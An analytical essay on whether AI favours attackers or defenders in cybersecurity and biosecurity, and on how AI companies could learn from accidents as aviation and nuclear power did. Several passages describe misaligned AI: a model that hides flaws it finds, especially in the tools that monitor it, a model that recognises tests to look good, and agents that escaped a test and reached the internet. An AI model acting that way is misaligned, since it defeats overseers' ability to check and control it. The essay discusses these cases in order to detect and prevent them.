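IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) describes Glasswing's early access as limited to a few major technology companies. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants. Even 200 organisations are a tiny fraction of those that attackers might target.

Organisations outside the project still benefit when a partner repairs software they use, but only once they install the patch. Releasing a patch can put users who are slow to install it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program, which often reveals the flaw.

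The head start was also short. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Suppose a partner found a flaw on the first day, took two weeks to write a patch and had customers who needed Verizon's median of 43 days to install it:

14 + 43 = 57 days

Half the customers would still have been unprotected after 57 days, and if a flaw had been found in the second week, even more would have been unprotected at the deadline. Fable's safeguards probably gave defenders extra time, but open models may be only months behind and may have no effective safeguards.

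A head start for defenders would be better if it also went to the people who install patches. A hospital may have no programmers to repair code, but it could use help finding which of its machines run the affected software and testing an update without interrupting patients' treatment.

### How to tell who is winning in software

The number of software flaws found cannot show whether defenders are ahead, because a rising count may mean better detection or worse software. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is a reason to measure how close defenders are to finding every flaw. That requires an estimate of the total number of flaws, which could be made with mark-and-recapture, the method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake.

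Suppose two teams search the same program independently. One finds 80 flaws, the other finds 60, and 48 appear on both lists. The second team found 60% of the flaws that the first team knew about, so it probably found about 60% of all the flaws:

Estimated total: 60 ÷ 60% = 100

Found by at least one team: 80 + 60 − 48 = 92

About 8 flaws would remain. If the teams used similar AI models, their lists would overlap more and the estimate would be too low, so at least one team should use a different method. Repeating the exercise on each new version would show whether developers were removing flaws faster than they added them.

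Defenders also need to know how long each flaw stays open on real machines, from the first sign that attackers can use it until nearly all users have the patch. Researchers should report this separately for large companies, hospitals, schools and small firms. They should also report financial losses and interrupted services, because if they only count exploited flaws, a defaced website counts the same as a closed hospital. Verizon has partial data on ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It appeared in 48% of breaches, up from 44%, but 69% of its victims did not pay.

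If exposure times and losses fell for two years while attackers had access to models as capable as Mythos, that would be strong evidence that defenders were keeping up. If exposure times fell at technology companies but rose at hospitals, an average of the two would hide the increase.

### Why vaccines arrive late

A software company can send a patch to a million computers almost as easily as to one, but a factory has to make a vaccine and then each person has to be vaccinated separately, while the pathogen copies itself.

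Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes Covid-19 on 11 January 2020. The American company Moderna designed its vaccine within two days of that. But no country authorised a fully tested vaccine until Britain approved the one made by Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence appeared. About 1.5 million people had died by then. An AI that could design a vaccine instantly would have saved only two of those days. It would have to speed up trials and manufacturing to make a large difference.

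In 2021, the G7 group of large economies backed a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. Suppose 100 people have a disease when scientists identify it. Cases could grow very differently over 100 days depending on how fast it spreads:

Doubling every week: about 14 doublings, or 1.6 million people

Doubling every two weeks: about 7 doublings, or 13,000 people

Slowing the spread therefore matters at least as much as a faster vaccine. Masks, cleaner indoor air and quick detection can help before anyone has designed a vaccine, and they work against new diseases.

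Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for future work, and vaccines seem to fit their conditions badly. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, so a defender relying on vaccines would have to prepare for every pathogen an attacker might choose. Even a good vaccine rarely protects everyone. Extra investment on both sides might therefore favour the attacker for a long time, as it does with missiles.

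### Controls on materials and DNA orders

Defenders have a better chance of stopping a biological attack before it begins. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. American laboratories must register with the government before holding certain dangerous pathogens and toxins.

Someone without access to a pathogen might try to build one from custom-made DNA. The supplier can compare each order with the sequences of known threats and check who the customer is. Many leading suppliers do this through a voluntary industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

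Like the border wall, these checks can be bypassed. If nine out of ten companies screen their orders, a determined buyer can look for the one that doesn't. Getting more companies to screen might therefore help more than making the best company's screening slightly more accurate. Kapoor and Narayanan also suggest asking trusted experts to try to defeat the controls with AI's help, so that companies and governments can find the gaps before attackers do.

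Governments could measure this defence directly by having investigators place harmless test orders with every known supplier and publish the share that the suppliers stopped. If 57 of 60 suppliers stopped the orders, the three that did not would matter more than the 95% success rate.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The controls matter less if AI cannot help an untrained person do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether it can. The researchers randomly divided 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without their usual safety filters for the trial.

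Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals and safety training but no instructions for the experiments. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that resemble steps in making a virus: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that is widely used in gene therapy and does not cause disease. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

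With AI: 4 of 77 succeeded (5.2%)

With the internet only: 5 of 76 succeeded (6.6%)

The difference could easily be due to chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, and the AI group usually got further through the steps of each task. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. In the DNA task, models often gave wrong sequences or materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for supplies sooner, but its requests were correct about as often as the other group's.

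The models may still have helped. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

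The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials, and they did the steps as separate tasks. These differences support Kapoor and Narayanan's emphasis on physical barriers. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training, or a friend to ask.

### What newer models change

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a different result when novices solved biology problems on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews both studies. They also outperformed experts. The two studies used several of the same models, so the difference probably comes from the kind of work, since it is easier to learn what to do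 from a chatbot than to gain the skill to do it.

Models have improved since then. SecureBio (2026), which tests AI for biological risks, found in April that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat every expert's score on its knowledge tests. The model's results on more practical tests were also strong but less conclusive. Anthropic treats its Claude Opus 5 as able to help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but not new kinds. Anthropic uses this cautious classification to choose safeguards, and it does not establish that a novice with the model could make such a weapon.

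Nobody can extrapolate the effect of these models from the 2025 trial. Better answers might have helped participants who received the wrong DNA sequence but not those who contaminated their cells. People with some biological training may gain more than novices, because they can recognise a bad answer and already have some of the practical skill.

A new trial should therefore be larger and include trained people as well as novices. If 6.6% of one group succeeded and AI doubled that share, researchers would need about 320 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about four times the size of the 2025 trial. Easier tasks or more time would let more people succeed, which would reduce the number of participants needed.

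Testing is also slow. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time companies had released better models. MCNAIR, reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the later Claude Mythos 5.1, also points out that the assessment depends on tests that need a lot of human work. Unlike a single trial, a standing laboratory that repeated the same tasks with each major model would show a trend.

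Governments could run drills to measure how long they take to notice an unfamiliar disease, produce the first million doses of a vaccine and distribute them. If AI made attackers' laboratory work faster while those times stayed the same, defenders would be falling behind even if no attack had happened.

### When defenders rely on the same AI

Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience against misuse, but much of their argument would also apply to a misaligned AI system. Once a software flaw is patched, neither people nor AI systems can exploit it, and a DNA company can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether a person or an AI system placed it.

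The argument is weaker where defenders depend on AI. Suppose a misaligned model searches a program with 100 flaws, finds 90 and reports 85. Its owner would be pleased with the result but would not learn of five flaws the model had found. Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation assumes that defenders miss flaws by chance, but here the attacker, the model itself, would have selected those five.

A second search with an unrelated tool could expose the omitted flaws. If the tool finds 80% of flaws, it would probably catch four of the five. A copy of the same model might leave out the same five, just as one untrustworthy copy might approve another's work. Hugging Face's use of AI in July to detect OpenAI's agents is encouraging because AI can help catch misbehaving AI if the same fault does not affect both.

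Glasswing shows how far defenders already rely on a model's judgement, though neither Anthropic nor Garrity reports that Mythos Preview hid any flaws. Of the flaws for which Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had called 91.5% serious, while the software's maintainers had called only 51.3% serious. This looks like an ordinary error on the side of caution. Underrating flaws would be harder to notice, because maintainers with a long backlog would have little reason to check the ones a model had called minor.

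CSET adds that AI components are often vulnerable themselves, and that removing manual controls could leave an organisation less able to cope during an attack. A criminal who took over a company's security model might gain access to everything the model protects. Defenders can limit this risk by letting the model suggest repairs but not install them, although systems then stay vulnerable for longer while a person approves each repair.

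Developers could test whether a model conceals flaws it finds by planting known ones in a copy of some software. They could put half in ordinary programs and half in the tools that monitor or restrict the model. If the model reported 90% of the first kind but only 60% of the second, the developer should stop relying on it for security work until someone explained the gap. The second kind might simply be harder to find, so an unrelated model should search the same code for comparison. A capable model might also recognise the test and report everything, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

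## Whether there is time to learn from accidents

Many safeguards in reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and medicines exist because people changed a design, rule or habit after something went badly wrong. The changes took between several months and several years, and people learned some lessons only after a second disaster. AI companies release new models every few months, so a model may no longer be in use by the time people learn from an accident involving it.

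### How flying became safe

In 1959, when jet travel was new, more than 35 of every million jet departures ended in a fatal accident, according to Boeing data cited in Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety*. By 1969 the figure was below 5. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) shows a further 60% fall in the rate from the previous decade to the latest one. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts propeller-driven airliners as well as jets. It found one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016.

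At the 1959 rate, the 33.1 million jet departures in 2025 would have led to more than 1,100 fatal accidents, or about three a day. Boeing counted three that year. It left out the Air India crash in June, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet determined the cause.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues credit increasingly strict regulation for the improvement in aviation safety in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) also credits training, safety culture and above all better aircraft. It divides jets into four generations, which entered service in 1952, 1964, 1980 and 1988. Fourth-generation jets have about a third of the fatal accident rate of third-generation jets. Technology probably deserves somewhat less credit than Airbus gives it, because Airbus makes most of the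 fourth-generation jets now flying, and the airlines that can afford new aircraft may also train their pilots better.

For the comparison with AI, it matters that new generations of airliners arrived slowly. Airlines flew each generation for at least eight years before the next arrived, and the newest dates from 1988. When investigators found a fault, thousands of similar aircraft were still flying, so a correction could protect passengers for decades.

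### From accident to rule

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, began the first jet passenger service on 2 May 1952. Exactly a year later, one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43 people. Another broke up near the Italian island of Elba on 10 January 1954, killing 35. De Havilland then modified everything its engineers thought could have caused the crash, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later, a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

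The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains what the engineers had missed. Investigators put a whole Comet cabin in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate flights. The metal cracked at the corner of a window after the equivalent of 3,060 flights. De Havilland's own test cabin had lasted 16,000, but the company had earlier pumped it up to twice the normal pressure, which strengthened the metal at the window corners. No Comet in service had received this treatment.

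From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to test for this kind of wear on a cabin that had not already been through strength tests. AI developers can make a similar mistake if they test one version of a model and release another.

After the new rule, manufacturers began designing aircraft so that if one part cracked, others would carry the load. The FAA (2011) lists two such aircraft that failed anyway. One lost a wing in 1976, and the other lost part of its tail in 1977. Regulators now also expect manufacturers to work out how quickly cracks grow, so that inspectors can find them in time.

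American drug law changed faster. Thalidomide had harmed more than 10,000 children by the time its maker withdrew it, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). The withdrawal began in November 1961, and President Kennedy signed a new drug law on 10 October 1962. The law required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. Previously, they could start selling if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

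Congress was already considering drug legislation, however. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, mainly about drug prices and advertising, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. The disaster led Congress to add new safety provisions to his bill and support it unanimously. Americans learned mostly from harm in other countries. Only 17 of the affected births were in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug.

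Europe took much longer after the Seveso accident. On 10 July 1976, a chemical plant near that Italian town released a cloud containing dioxin, which is highly toxic. Nobody died immediately, but nearly 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The authorities took about two weeks to start evacuating residents. In June 1982, the European Community adopted a directive requiring companies with such plants to identify their hazards, prepare for emergencies and make sure neighbours knew what to do. Governments had until January 1984 to put it into effect.

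Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations without waiting for a law. The institute inspects its members' plants and circulates reports of what goes wrong. The companies had an unusually strong motive, because another accident at any one plant could have turned the public against all of them.

| Accident | Response | Time taken | New AI models in that time, at one every six months |
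|---|---|---|---|
| Comet crash near Elba, January 1954 | British testing rule, July 1956 | 2½ years | 5 |
| Thalidomide withdrawn, November 1961 | US drug law, October 1962 | 11 months | About 2 |
| Seveso release, July 1976 | European directive, June 1982 | 6 years | 12 |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | Operators' institute, December 1979 | 9 months | 1 or 2 |

The table understates the delay, because a new rule or institute takes time to change what people do. It also measures from the disaster, although there had often been earlier warnings.

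### What makes learning possible

A similar incident preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, the same type of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the open valve in time. An engineer at the company that had designed both reactors warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

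Airlines had the same problem. On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same kind of crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

In 1976 the United States set up a national system for reporting mistakes and close calls in aviation. Pilots and controllers send their reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before sharing them. The FAA pays for the system but does not run it, because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that can take away their licence. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The industry calls the wider principle *just culture*, under which employers do not punish honest mistakes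 but may still punish recklessness.

Doctors play a similar role for medicines. In 1961 William McBride, an Australian doctor, wrote to the Lancet that malformations affected up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with about 1.5% normally. According to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*, the disaster led to systematic reporting of this kind.

Reports are of little use if only the people who might be at fault investigate them. The NTSB investigates American air accidents but cannot write rules or impose fines, so it rarely has to defend its own decisions. This left it free to criticise the FAA for the 2025 Washington collision. Courts may not use its conclusions as evidence in claims for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

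Even aviation learns from accidents unevenly. A treaty requires countries to investigate accidents and report on them, but IATA found that they had completed only 63% of the reports due on accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 81% in a group of former Soviet states and 19% in Africa. IATA has since collected the recommendations from finished reports so that airlines can learn from crashes in other countries.

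Competitors also have to share what they learn. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* describes how De Havilland published its findings about the Comet and discussed them with other manufacturers. This helped the next generation of jets, including those of its rivals. An AI company might be more reluctant, because an account of how its agents escaped their restrictions could help attackers. It could first share the details privately with other developers, as researchers do with software flaws.

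### Are some accidents unavoidable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however hard people try to learn from earlier ones. These systems are *complex*, so their parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also *tightly coupled*, so one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little time to step in.

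A university is complex but loosely coupled, because staff can usually take a few days to fix a timetabling mistake. A nuclear reactor is complex and tightly coupled. Perrow's leading example was Three Mile Island, where operators faced a flood of alarms and a misleading indicator light. He wrote that "the system caused the accident, not the operators," as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019).

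Perrow thought managers faced a dilemma, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires staff to follow a central plan immediately. Extra safety devices help with some failures but also add parts that can interact. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power but keep and improve air travel and chemical plants.

Other researchers looked for organisations that seemed to escape this fate. Their early work covered air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where crews in their teens and twenties launch and land jets on a crowded deck. In one well-known story, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine might suck it in. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day they publicly commended the sailor.

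These researchers called such places *high-reliability organisations*. They answered Perrow's dilemma by arguing that one crew can work in both ways, following rank when things are routine and deferring to whoever knows most when they are not. The management scholars Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe added other habits, such as treating a close call as evidence of a fault rather than proof that the safeguards work. They also warned against convenient labels. For example, NASA staff had classed the damage to the space shuttle Columbia as a maintenance matter before it broke up in 2003.

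The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons, and found more support for Perrow's. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and raised a sabotage alarm. A wiring fault set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, and pilots there prepared to take off in fighters carrying nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them on the runway.

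Airliners are good evidence against a strong version of Perrow's view, because they became far safer even though they are complex and tightly coupled. But both his theory and high-reliability theory are hard to refute. Perrow never claimed that such accidents would be frequent, so a decade without one doesn't prove him wrong. And if an organisation with a good record has a disaster, supporters of high-reliability theory can say that it was not really a high-reliability organisation. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident than he was that accidents can be prevented.

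### What the two theories predict for AI companies

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face looks like one of Perrow's accidents. Nobody intended or expected agents to use a software package service to talk to one another. On his theory, new monitors and shutdown tools will prevent some incidents but will also give agents more systems to interfere with. The remedy would be to reduce complexity and coupling by running fewer agents together, sharing fewer services between them and making them wait for approval before risky steps. By Perrow's reasoning, a company would do better to abandon a project that could not work under these limits.

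The high-reliability researchers would look first at the people, asking why news of the agents' message board did not reach the leaders handling the July incident, and whether staff dismissed the June alert because "hacking test" was a convenient label for it. They would expect a company that rewarded people for raising concerns to have fewer incidents than a rival using the same technology.

Future incident records could help decide between the high-reliability view and Perrow's. If incidents fell sharply at companies that changed their habits but not their systems, that would support the high-reliability view, whereas a fall only at companies that also isolated their agents would support Perrow's.

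Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk work, the people and the AI system must together function as a high-reliability organisation. A hospital using AI would need to work this way even if its AI supplier already did.

### Which practices would transfer

In *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, asks what AI companies could borrow from this research. He describes the piece as rough notes from about ten hours of reading. He expects several practices to transfer: tracking failures and learning from them, auditing how the company really operates, resisting oversimplification, and passing information on quickly.

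Arnold is less sure about letting the most knowledgeable person decide, because the best designer of AI models may have little sense of how they could go wrong. He also thinks the advice to focus on day-to-day operations instead of strategy suits a control room better than a research company.

Arnold's main doubt is about feedback. Reactor operators, air traffic controllers and hospital staff repeat roughly the same tasks, and their mistakes usually show up soon. AI researchers keep doing new things. He suspects that designing new aircraft or studying dangerous pathogens in a laboratory would be a closer match to AI research.

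This doubt has weakened since AI companies began running large numbers of agents, because that work is much more like operating a plant. In July, agents were back on the internet within two days of OpenAI's repair, so anyone checking could soon see that the repair hadn't held. The doubt remains strong for a model that behaves well until it gets a chance to do serious harm, since its good behavior would give its developers false confidence.

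Arnold's follow-up, *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023), considers how long the change might take. A group of five American hospitals reported cutting serious safety events to zero over about eight years. Arnold is not sure he believes the figure, but he treats the eight years as a warning and points out that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds of human-level AI by 2030. One hospital group is weak evidence for a timetable, and a new company may be easier to change than an old hospital. But a company that starts changing its habits only after a serious accident will probably finish too late for its next few models.

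He also asks whether staff would stop when the plan requires it. A pause leaves staff with nothing to do, makes some fear for their jobs, and may send some to less careful competitors. A former laboratory worker told him that biologists tend to do the least safety work they can, and that managers argue for the lowest danger category. AI companies that grade their own models and alerts face the same temptation.

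### AI's pace

Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after Mythos Preview, and OpenAI was preparing Astra for release less than a month after the Hugging Face break-in. At that pace, AI companies would release several models even in the nine months the nuclear industry took to set up its institute.

The AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but four months later, at the start of December, it had not become law. That is not slow by historical standards, since the American drug law took 11 months despite far more public anger. Work on both bills began before the events that drew attention to them, which suggests that preparing legislation in advance is one of the few ways to shorten the delay.

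Waiting for a disaster to create political support for costly measures is dangerous, though Mengesha reports that many researchers expect governments to accept them only after harmful incidents or near misses. Eguiluz and colleagues relate this to a dilemma described by David Collingridge. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody can foresee its harms, but by the time the harms are clear, people depend on it too much to change it easily. Eguiluz and colleagues favour rules that regulators can adjust and supervised trials that an authority can suspend if they go wrong.

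Independent investigation is also at an early stage. METR's review of the July break-in did not cover why staff had let the tests continue. An air accident investigator would examine that question as part of the job and would have a legal right to the records.

In some ways, AI companies can learn faster than airlines did. Boeing counts 998 million jet departures since 1959. A popular AI service may handle that many requests in a day, so common faults show up quickly. Investigators needed months to reproduce the Comet airliner's failure in a tank, but a developer that has kept the model and its logs can rerun a situation a thousand times in an afternoon. A correction can also reach every copy on the company's servers at once, while an airline has to modify its aircraft one by one.

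These advantages are greatest for frequent, minor faults. They are smaller for rare events that involve many agents and other companies' computers, because such events are hard to recreate. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that the first serious failure will leave nobody able to correct it, in which case these advantages would not help.

### Counting repeats

The clearest sign that a company is learning fast enough would be that each new model repeats fewer of the old failures. The company would need to define a repeat by its cause, such as agents reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to block it. It would also have to allow for growth in use. Suppose one model causes 40 such incidents and its successor causes 60:

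Older model: 40 incidents ÷ 10 million hours of work = 4 per million hours

Newer model: 60 incidents ÷ 30 million hours of work = 2 per million hours

The incident rate has halved, so the company has learned something, but outsiders face 50% more incidents than before. Airlines did better over the last two decades. Boeing reports that the number of fatal accidents fell by about half even though departures rose by 22%.

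Better monitoring can raise the number of recorded incidents even when models' behaviour improves. An outside body could avoid this problem by testing every new model, before release, on a library of past incidents. It should change the details each time, because a model might otherwise do well by recognising a famous case. The results would be most informative if companies contributed to a shared library, so that each developer's models were also tested on incidents involving other developers' models.

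If a company needs five months to find and correct the cause of an incident but releases a new model every three months, the next model will still have the fault. To avoid this, the company has to investigate faster or delay the release.

Finally, investigators should check whether smaller incidents of the same kind came before each serious one. Smaller incidents preceded both the Hugging Face break-in and the Washington collision. As long as that pattern holds, a company that acts on small failures has a chance to prevent large ones. If serious AI incidents began to happen without smaller ones first, learning faster would not be enough, and developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before running the model.
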